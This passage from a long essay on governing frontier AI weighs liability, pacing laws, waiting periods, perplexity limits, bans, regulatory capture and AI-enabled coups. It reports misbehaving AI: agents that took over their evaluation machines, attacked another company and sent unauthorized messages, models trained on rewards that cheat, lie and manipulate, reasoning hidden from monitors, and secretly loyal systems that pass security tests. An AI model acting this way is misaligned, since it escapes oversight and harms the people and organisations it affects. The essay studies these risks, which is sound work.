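| Small groups nested inside larger ones | Possible, through national rules and industry bodies | Possible, through agreements among allies |

The failures in monitoring and penalties do the most damage. A developer that can't tell whether its rivals are keeping a promise has little reason to keep its own. These are failures of present arrangements, and inspectors or binding contracts could fix some of them.

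Another difference, which is harder to fix, is that most of the people a careless AI company might harm are outside the group that would make the rules. A herder who overgrazes the meadow has less grass next year, along with everyone else in the village. A club of developers could therefore govern itself well by Ostrom's standards and still leave the public exposed, for example by agreeing to share little information about accidents. Kapoor and Narayanan call for "polycentric" governance, a term closely associated with Ostrom that means having many centers of decision. This would give some of those outsiders a say, but it would take time to build. The Alanya fishers needed more than ten years of trial and error to settle the rules for about a hundred people.

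### When safety pays

Companies in many industries have cut corners on safety because someone else bore the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this race to the bottom ended in garment manufacturing, meatpacking, steamboat travel, mining and early aviation once regulation made companies bear that cost themselves.

Liability gives companies a reason to spend money on preventing harm if they expect courts to make them pay for the harm they cause. Insurance turns the risk of future damages into a yearly bill, since an insurer can inspect a client, charge more for bad practice or refuse coverage. Narayanan and Kapoor cite malpractice liability as one reason doctors don't hand their decisions to a chatbot.

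Liability is a weaker incentive when the possible harm is larger than the company. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $20 billion a year, but the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. A precaution that costs $3 billion and halves the risk would save the public $10 billion but the company only half a billion, so a company counting only its own money would turn it down. Insurance doesn't solve this, because an insurer would struggle to pay for such a disaster and has no past ones to base a price on. Liability is thus best suited to accidents that are serious but survivable. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a similar problem, that a very powerful company might bring down civilization before the market punished it, and their answer is to keep any company from becoming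 that powerful.

They offer self-driving cars as evidence that customers and regulators can reward companies for being careful. Waymo was cautious and led the field. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its license and was closing when they wrote. Uber, which was known for its lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla's case was unsettled, and even with it included, four companies are too few to establish a rule. The example also depends on regulators who could revoke a license and on accidents that happened on public streets, and neither condition holds for research inside a company.

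Dario Amodei of Anthropic believes that competition for staff can also help push AI companies toward responsible practices. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "race to the top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market-like pressure pushes its rivals to copy it. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some such practice, and that he asks each of them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become "much more interested" in the practice. He reports that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

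The mechanism is plausible, because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But the evidence is one chief executive's recollection, and he has an interest in the conclusion. He names no practice or rival, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. A proper test would list Anthropic's safety practices by date, record when each rival adopted them, and compare the practices that candidates had mentioned with those they had not. It would also check whether rivals copied the most demanding practices and kept them when a competitor pulled ahead. Anthropic's softening of its own central safety commitment, which was the most demanding to keep, counts against the idea.

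Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with employee-like access, may be a better example. Anthropic committed to them first, and a White House accord then encouraged similar steps across the industry. Because the government took part, recruitment can't be the whole explanation. Amodei also concedes that the race to the top works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. He now wants legislation as well, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, so even the chief advocate of the race to the top doesn't think it is enough.

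### How far the past is a guide

History gives considerable support to the view that institutions will adapt in time. People have repeatedly responded to dangerous new industries with inspectors, courts, insurers and professional rules, often after contemporaries had called the problem hopeless. Anyone who predicts that such responses will fail for AI needs to explain why.

Speed is such a reason. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a "capability-control gap":

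G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI stands for the relevant capabilities of AI systems at time t, and C_control for the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, limit and interrupt those systems. The formula is shorthand, since there is no agreed way to measure either, but it helps show what the historical record leaves out. Past reforms are evidence that C_control eventually rises, but safety depends on whether it is high enough whenever a serious mistake is possible. A widening gap doesn't prove that control has failed, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, because the safeguards may have margin to spare, and a steady gap may already be unsafe.

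The record is also selective. Passengers died in steamboat explosions for years before adequate safety laws were passed, and the industry and the country survived and learned from them. Many such recoveries are still weak evidence about a technology whose worst mistakes might be permanent, or one that changes more in a year than steamboats did in a generation. Narayanan and Kapoor call their forecast the median outcome and give no probabilities. A person could agree that it is the most likely outcome and still want protection against the others. A more reassuring precedent would be a technology that changed from month to month and that institutions brought under control before its first serious accident.

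## The case for slowing or stopping the research so that institutions can keep up

People who doubt that institutions can move much faster often want to slow the technology so that rules can keep up. Supporters of a slowdown disagree about when it should begin and how to bring it about. Others think a slowdown is not enough and want a ban.

### What the companies' own employees asked for

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed a public letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that automated AI research might push AI capabilities beyond what anyone can understand or control, and that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. The published list has 1,171 names, and the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts the total at over 1,300. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and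 the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, so that slowing down would be an option. They did not ask anyone to slow down. Such a modest request is easy to sign, so the list of names doesn't show how many of them would accept a slowdown today. The letter may still be useful. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because it helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Common knowledge matters in an assurance game, where each party prefers to hold back if it trusts the others to do the same.

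The letter also does not define "pacing". The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses the term to mean controlling when developers in one country, or everywhere, build AI above a specified capability level. A law would have to set that level and establish who decides whether a model has reached it.

### Amodei's proposed law

Amodei first set out a three-step plan in September, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Companies would begin by admitting embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such deals difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China. Amodei argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if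 developers spent it on alignment, because researchers still have much to learn from existing models.

On November 30 he proposed five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them as follows:

1. Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks when they begin to train it and when they begin to use it internally, as well as before release. They would also report serious incidents.
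2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, in an arrangement similar to bank supervision.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance its next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend this waiting period, and safety work would be exempt.
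5. Regulators could stop the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without a matching improvement in safety.

The first two would extend the law to internal deployment. The fifth comes closest to governing the pace, but Amodei would let an agency set the thresholds and suggests no values for them.

### What a waiting period would do

The waiting period is specific enough for anyone to calculate its effect. If a company needs B days to build a model with the help of the last one, and must then wait W days before the new model can help with the next, each generation takes B + W days. The most generations it can complete in a year is:

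N = 365 / (B + W)

Anthropic is already testing a 14-day wait on its own models, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The table compares that wait with the ones Amodei wants the law to require.

| Days to build a model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 a year | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 90 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
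| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 52.1 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| Close to 0 | No limit | 26.1 | 6.1 | 4.1 |

A 14-day wait between model generations hardly matters while each model takes half a year to build. As automation shortens the building time, the wait takes up more of the cycle. If building took almost no time, waits of 14, 60 or 90 days would limit a company to about 26, 6 or 4 generations a year. A company that now builds a model every 90 days could never exceed its present rate under a 90-day wait, however good its automated researchers became.

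The wait would also give people time to examine a model before it shapes its successor. OpenAI took from May to July 2026 to understand the significance of its agents' unauthorized messages, which suggests that a two-week wait may be too short. A wait of 60 or 90 days might have been barely long enough.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, called the proposed waits "too fast" and said that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The formula supports his view in one respect, because it limits how often new generations appear but not how much each one improves on the last. If four generations appeared in a year, and each brought as much improvement as a year of research does now, the world would get four years of progress in that year. The waits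 might even encourage bigger improvements, since a company limited to a few generations a year has a reason to put as much as it can into each.

Companies could also find ways around the rule. A model that has finished its wait can keep working on successors while a newer one is still waiting. A company could therefore run two lines of models and produce new ones twice as often, with each line still obeying the limit. Companies might also avoid the wait through a series of small upgrades, none of which counts as a "much more capable" model.

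The exemption for safety work would also be hard to police, because a company could honestly describe work as safety research and still end up with a more capable model. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been intertwined with progress in AI as a whole. One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers and was essential to the early AI assistants.

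Developers that the law does not bind, such as foreign companies, could still let each new model start work on its successor immediately.

### OpenAI's limits on capability

OpenAI's leaders propose to limit how capable models become rather than how often new ones appear. On November 22 Pachocki suggested common limits that developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. Altman backed the idea, as *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reported. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For each token, the model assigns probabilities to everything that might come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, the log-perplexity over n tokens is:

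L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Lower scores are better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the usual choice, a score of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and a score of 0.70 means about 50%.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the scores at which new abilities appeared in OpenAI's models. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of written-out reasoning. Abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics that OpenAI calls transformative appeared below 0.8, and after an upgrade to a model at about 0.76, answers to long-standing mathematical questions began arriving one after another. Pachocki expects further abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. This is a good argument for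 agreeing on a limit in advance, because by the time a company sees a dangerous ability, it has already built a model that has it.

Pachocki's milestone might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. He reported in September that this method was becoming less reliable. Models mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that trainers have to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing their reasoning down. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the idea a broader purpose in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for evolving limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, on the grounds that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it is far beyond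 their understanding.

Perplexity has serious weaknesses, several of which Pachocki listed himself, according to Mint's *Explained*. Companies test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and near that floor a small change could mean a large leap in intelligence. Perplexity also misses any improvement made after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite coming almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training and reasoning. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of that progress, so Pachocki's proposal would depend heavily on its "other measurements".

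### Acting only if a threshold is passed

The Institute for Progress would not restrict the research until there was evidence of danger. Under its "if-then" design, the government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. A company that passed a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff to other work. They would go to running existing models for more customers, building new applications, and making further automation safer through better models or stronger defenses in society. The institute says AI might still improve much faster under this arrangement than it does today.

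Agreeing to the thresholds could appeal to people who disagree about the future. Some doubt that there is anything to slow down. In Scientific American, Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech accused the big AI companies of joining a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement, and the institute itself notes that Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent speedup in capabilities as of August 2026. A skeptic who thinks the thresholds will never matter gives up little by agreeing to them.

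But resources do not automatically go where a regulator wants them. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra-class models, most of the freed computing power went to other models, so incentives would have to be strong enough to direct it to safer uses. Someone would also have to notice when a company passed a threshold and respond before the research went much further. The institute itself asks how long policymakers would have to decide if progress stays exponential.

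### Slowing down now

Paul Christiano doubts that it is safe to wait before slowing down. He headed safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026 and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he spoke only for himself in his Hinton Lectures, a 2026 series on the dangers of advanced AI. Rob Wiblin, who introduced the lectures on his podcast, summarized Christiano's advice as probably slowing down now, until developers have the security, governance and risk management to slow down later, when it matters. The if-then design assumes that developers will be able to slow down when necessary, but nobody has built the means to do so yet.

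Training rewards models for high scores. He says this produces systems that pursue scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. He also expects automated research to make capabilities grow much faster within a year or two, and perhaps soon to produce billions of agents that outperform the best humans at almost everything. If those agents still had the wrong aims, they might be able to overpower human institutions.

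Christiano's main example is the July incident in which OpenAI's agents took over the computers running their own evaluation and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. He thinks it followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim for full control. Those exceptions are large enough that the incident, though strong evidence that training can produce agents that ignore their limits, is much weaker evidence that they would try to take over.

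Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He says this is a subjective judgment, not based on a quantitative model or comparable past events. Even a much smaller risk could justify starting early to develop ways to slow the research, if they would take years to put in place and the dangerous period might begin in one or two.

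### Banning superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules and a review process in place. Penalties would be up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, according to their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The bill's supporters included employees of AI companies. One of them, the OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

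The best argument for a ban is that nobody knows where the safe thresholds are. According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that judging models case by case will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become. OpenAI cannot say what will appear at its next scores, which supports their argument. If superintelligence would kill everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, a slower route to it helps only if the extra time produces a solution.

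A ban still has to define which systems it covers. The one-page summary covered systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The sponsors' later announcement, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covered only those that exceed it across most domains. Both versions also covered systems capable of disempowering humanity, a capability that would be very hard to test for safely. Casar also said in the announcement that the bill would halt AI's capacity to develop new AI in place of humans, which would apply directly to automated research.

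The temporary pause has a clearer threshold. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a figure the department's head would adjust each year. A regulator can count operations more easily than it can measure intelligence, but developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing. The pause would also forbid training, modifying or fine-tuning the covered systems. Taken literally, that could stop a company from retraining a model to fix a dangerous fault.

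The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky and Soares's organization, proposes a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training, restricts dangerous research, and tracks AI chips and their use. People would keep access to today's safe applications, and the halt would last until development could go ahead without the risk of catastrophe. That could take decades if nobody knew how to meet this condition.

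### Lost benefits, China and enforcement

The most direct objection to any slowdown is that it delays cures, new technologies and economic growth. How much this matters depends on how much safer the delay would make AI. Suppose that advanced AI would bring the same benefits every year for a century, unless a permanent catastrophe ended them at the start. A one-year delay would lose one year of benefits, so it would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. This estimate is very rough, and it ignores that people who are dying now would lose the benefits of faster progress without living to see the gain in safety. But it shows why people who agree about the benefits can still disagree about pacing, if they differ on whether a year would make AI any safer.

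The Institute for Progress replies that pacing need not slow innovation overall, since resources moved out of risky research could go toward spreading the benefits of existing models. This is persuasive for a short or partial slowdown but less so for a long ban, because some benefits may require models that do not yet exist. Pachocki considers defense the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly, because people will need capable AI to secure computer systems and stop hostile agents. He adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

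Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His first reason is China, since he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would combine domestic rules with controls on chip exports and on China's remote use of data centers. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that the American lead is large enough to allow for reasonable precautions. A nine-month lead, however, would be gone after three generations if each 90-day wait delayed American companies by the full 90 days and their rival did not wait.

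A treaty that reliably bound China would remove this objection. Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Amodei's other reasons for opposing a pause, that AI has great benefits and that it can be built safely, would still apply. He and the supporters of a ban disagree most about whether AI can be built safely.

Critics also complain that the proposals are vague. Pachocki named no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) notes that Altman and Brockman did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman himself called their proposal a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman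 Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that mature methods for managing AI risk could easily take decades to develop, and that companies might get there faster by adopting imperfect commitments early and revising them often. This approach works when people can correct the mistakes that a bad threshold causes. If a mistake might be permanent, it would be safer to set the first threshold low and raise it as the evidence improves.

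OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested an international authority with the power to inspect the most capable systems. Pachocki's September essay is less definite about enforcement. It mentions outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies as possible enforcers without choosing among them. Amodei and the sponsors of the ban are clearer, and they would give the enforcer much more power. Amodei's regulators could forbid a company from using its own model on its own computers, and the department that Sanders and Casar want would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found.

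## The case that strong control is the greater danger

An agency that can forbid a company to use its own model has a great deal of power, and so does anyone who gains control of the agency. Some critics consider this power more dangerous than the AI itself. They fear that leading companies will turn the rules against their competitors, that a small group will use its control of AI to seize power, and that enforcement will require watching everyone.

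### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar and now co-chair of his council of science advisers, says Amodei's proposed law is an obvious example. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his complaint that the law would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

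Suppose that complying with a rule costs $20 million a year, whatever a company's size. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it on complying, while a startup with $40 million in revenue would spend half. The large company might dislike the rule and still benefit from it, because it would have fewer competitors.

Sacks's objection draws on public choice theory, which assumes that officials, voters and companies pursue their own interests in politics as they do in markets. If a rule earns one company $1 billion and costs each of 300 million people $5, the public loses $1.5 billion, more than the company gains. But the company will lobby hard for the rule, and hardly anyone will spend a day fighting over $5. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler concluded that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit.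 Between 1950 and 1974, the board that regulated American airlines received 79 applications from companies seeking to enter the scheduled domestic market and approved none.

This can happen without bribes, because regulators depend on the industry for information and may hope to work there later. They also get more blame for a disaster than for a useful product that never appears, which gives them a reason to delay. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), Sacks calls the idea of testing models before release a "DMV for AI", after the American motor vehicle offices known for their long lines.

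Amodei thinks that equating regulation with capture is too simple, since many people see regulation as a way to restrain companies. Sacks replied that rich industry groups persuade governments to write the rules they want, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026) reported. Earlier in the dispute, Amodei said that Anthropic had no reason to harm startups because tens of thousands of them were its customers, according to MEXC's *CEO Anthropic membantah 'klaim tidak akurat' dari czar AI Trump David Sacks*. This is a good answer for startups that buy Claude, but not for those that build or adapt competing models, which are the ones Sacks is worried about.

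The timing of Anthropic's warnings has added to the suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company confidentially filed for its share offering on June 1, 2026, and called for a coordinated slowdown or pause three days later. It raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and Amodei published his proposed law eleven days after trading began. He and six co-founders own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

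The Fudan analysis notes that figures used to warn of fast automation also advertise Anthropic's abilities to investors. But investors can also learn from the warnings that governments may restrict the company's main product, and the November essay came too late to raise the price of shares already sold. Amodei was working on AI's risks in 2016, before Anthropic existed. The timing alone is therefore weak evidence of his motives.

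Amodei's motives may not matter much. The economist Bruce Yandle described in 1983 how Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists on principle and the bootleggers because they sold more when the shops were closed. A sincere campaigner can help pass a law that mainly enriches someone else, or that enriches the campaigner. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's role even if his concern is genuine, because his company was winning the race. Karpf also objects to letting the industry police itself and thinks a race among unrestrained companies is likely to produce the worst outcomes, so he isn't arguing for less regulation.

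Sacks suggests that the companies slow down without waiting for a law. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reports that in September he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead", because their companies had a duopoly at the frontier, and to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law that would let them form a cartel. The worry about a cartel is reasonable, because cartels raise their profits by agreeing to produce less, and an agreement to delay new models could have the same effect.

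A company that slows down alone faces a collective action problem. Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

### Power without cooperation

Even dictators need other people to carry out their orders. During the Moscow coup of August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in established democracies. They describe three ways this might happen:

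- **Open loyalty.** A head of state or a general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. When he gives an illegal order, nobody is in a position to refuse it.
- **Secret loyalty.** The leaders of an AI project build systems that pass every security test but secretly serve them. The armed forces adopt these systems, which later turn against the government.
- **Exclusive access.** A few insiders are the only people who can use AI that is far better than any human at designing weapons, planning strategy or breaking into computers. They use it to build up their power until they can stage a coup.

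Automated research makes the second route easier, because fewer researchers would be in a position to notice a secret alteration and report it. The altered model could also pass its loyalty on to the successors it built.

Strong control might prevent all this or make it more likely, depending on who holds it. If a government merged all frontier research into one secure project, fewer people could misuse the technology, but those few would have no rivals. Freedom Bunker reported that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could shut it down.

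A dispute from early 2026 shows how officials might use such power. Anthropic's contract with the Department of Defense barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons, and the company refused to drop either condition. President Trump then told federal agencies to suspend use of Anthropic's technology, and the defense secretary declared the company a supply chain risk, according to Fudan University. Anthropic sued, and said the designation would cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. If the government could also have blocked Anthropic's training runs, refusing would have been much harder.

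### How weak control concentrates power

Leaving companies alone would not necessarily keep power spread out. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI defend commercial and national competition as a counterweight to concentrated power, according to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026). Competition can do this only while the competitors stay close, and automated research could separate them. If one company kept up the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR found at Anthropic for a year, while an equal rival stayed at the old rate, it would end the year almost eleven months ahead. It could then use its better automated researchers to extend the lead. In practice, rivals are speeding up too, but nothing ensures that they will do so equally.

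Outsiders might not notice, because a company can make these gains with models it never releases. On November 30 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, VandeHei and Allen reported. The attack needs too much computing power to be practical, and Anthropic made it public. A less scrupulous company could have kept a more practical attack secret.

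A law that delayed only the public release of powerful models would make this problem worse, since the developer could go on using them while everyone else waited. Limits on internal use, such as a waiting period, would instead restrain the company with the fastest automated research the most, giving slower rivals a better chance of keeping up. Although Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear concentrated power, they want more government oversight of frontier projects. They also want developers to share their most capable systems with several outside parties, and governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

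### Bostrom's surveillance remedy

Bostrom's remedy for a vulnerable world shows how far control might have to go. If almost anyone could destroy a city, punishing the culprit afterward would be useless, so the police would have to stop every attempt in advance. He imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name, around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and alerts a human officer to anything suspicious. The officer can question the wearer, or send a drone or the police.

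Bostrom would combine this policing with global governance strong enough to stop states from racing or sheltering dangerous work. He warns that surveillance could keep a despot in power, or let an intolerant majority impose its views on people who now find refuge in anonymity. A world government might suppress useful competition between states, and if a bad ideology or a special interest captured it, political progress could end everywhere at once. Even a system built only for emergencies would be risky, because a later ruler could switch it on. Bostrom says his hypothesis gives a reason for these measures, but he doesn't claim that they would do more good than harm overall.

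As one safeguard, he suggests designing the system to require agreement from several independent parties before it operates and to show each official only the information the task requires. In his imagined panopticon, people and AI also monitor the officers.

Controlling automated research does not require anything like this today. Frontier models need huge data centers, so inspectors can watch a few companies without monitoring people's homes. This could change as training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for a given capability fell by two thirds every year, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train now would take 10²⁵ in a little over four years and 10²³ in a little over eight. A permanent ban on models of that capability would therefore have to cover smaller and smaller computers. A slowdown avoids most of this problem if it really is temporary.

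### Safeguards against abuse

Size thresholds can spare small developers, but only if legislators set them well. Sacks says Anthropic wrote a draft bill circulating in Congress that covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Leading models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as much, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He warned that a startup fine-tuning a freely downloadable model above the threshold would presumably take on all the same duties, as OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* reported. But he conceded in October that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if it covered only true frontier companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

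Existing rules deal with both complaints. California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, reserves its heaviest duties for developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. Under European Commission guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The European Union's AI Act also uses 10²⁵ operations as a threshold, so the same number in the draft bill is not necessarily meant to catch startups.

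However, high thresholds can miss dangerous models that small companies build or adapt. As training becomes more efficient, a threshold of 10²⁷ would eventually also miss systems as capable as today's leading models. Someone would have to keep adjusting the threshold, and companies would lobby over every adjustment.

Using several independent auditors would make it harder for a company or an agency to control the verdict. Sacks doubts that METR is independent because, he says, it is intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff. METR has criticized Anthropic's evidence in public, but using auditors with different funders would address his doubt better than anyone's assurance. It also matters who chooses and pays the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories had been hiring their own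 pollution auditors. Those auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less.

Embedded evaluators need similar protection. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, and after the financial crisis, a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its examiners had become too deferential to the banks they supervised. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, as would limiting their freedom to take jobs with developers they had examined.

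The history of the US Patriot Act suggests that published rules and sunset clauses work best together. In 2001 Congress gave the government new powers to demand business records, set an expiry date for them, and then kept renewing them. The government secretly interpreted the law as allowing it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The public learned this only in 2013, from Edward Snowden's leaks, and Congress ended the program in 2015, when the powers were again due to expire. The expiry date forced Congress to make a decision, but it did little good until people knew how the government was using the law. An AI regulator could publish its thresholds and the reasons for each decision, withholding only details that would help an attacker, and companies could appeal to a court. Sunset clauses also carry a risk, because the industry could use each renewal to weaken a rule that was still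 necessary.

### Telling capture from protection

Supporters can make the same safety arguments for captured rules as for protective ones, so telling the two kinds of rules apart requires evidence from what they contain and what happens after they take effect.

| What to examine | Sign of capture | Sign of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Burden | Small developers pay for dangers that only the largest models pose | Duties rise with a model's danger and its developer's resources |
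| Other laws | Compliance protects companies from lawsuits and stricter state laws | Courts and states keep their powers |
| Enforcement | The agency blocks challengers and makes exceptions for the leaders | The agency also blocks the leaders and publishes its reasons |
| Results | New companies stop appearing while serious incidents continue | Serious incidents become rarer and new companies still appear |

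Amodei's plan does well in how it treats other laws. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that a federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from liability. A company that wanted only to shut out rivals would have little reason to leave itself open to lawsuits and fifty sets of state rules.

The burden is harder to judge. Amodei's essay describes a law for frontier companies, but on Sacks's account the draft bill would reach well beyond them. Sacks's charge would be much weaker if Anthropic accepted a higher threshold or an exemption based on revenue, and considerably more convincing if it insisted on 10²⁵ without explaining what dangers the smaller models pose.

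## How much time institutions will have

It takes years to agree on a threshold, train inspectors and find out whether a law is working. Optimists about governance think institutions have those years, but supporters of pacing doubt it. They disagree because they have different estimates of how soon AI systems will be able to do AI research without people, and how fast AI will improve once they can.

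### How the feedback loop works

Once AI systems can do the work of an AI company's researchers, better software gives the company more and better researchers, who improve the software further. This feedback loop may not speed up progress, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. In farming, drug development and computer hardware, keeping progress steady has taken more and more researchers. But *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up if sharing results and working in parallel save more effort than the harder problems add.

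In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) express this balance as a single number, r, the returns to research effort. It is roughly how many times software quality doubles each time research effort doubles.

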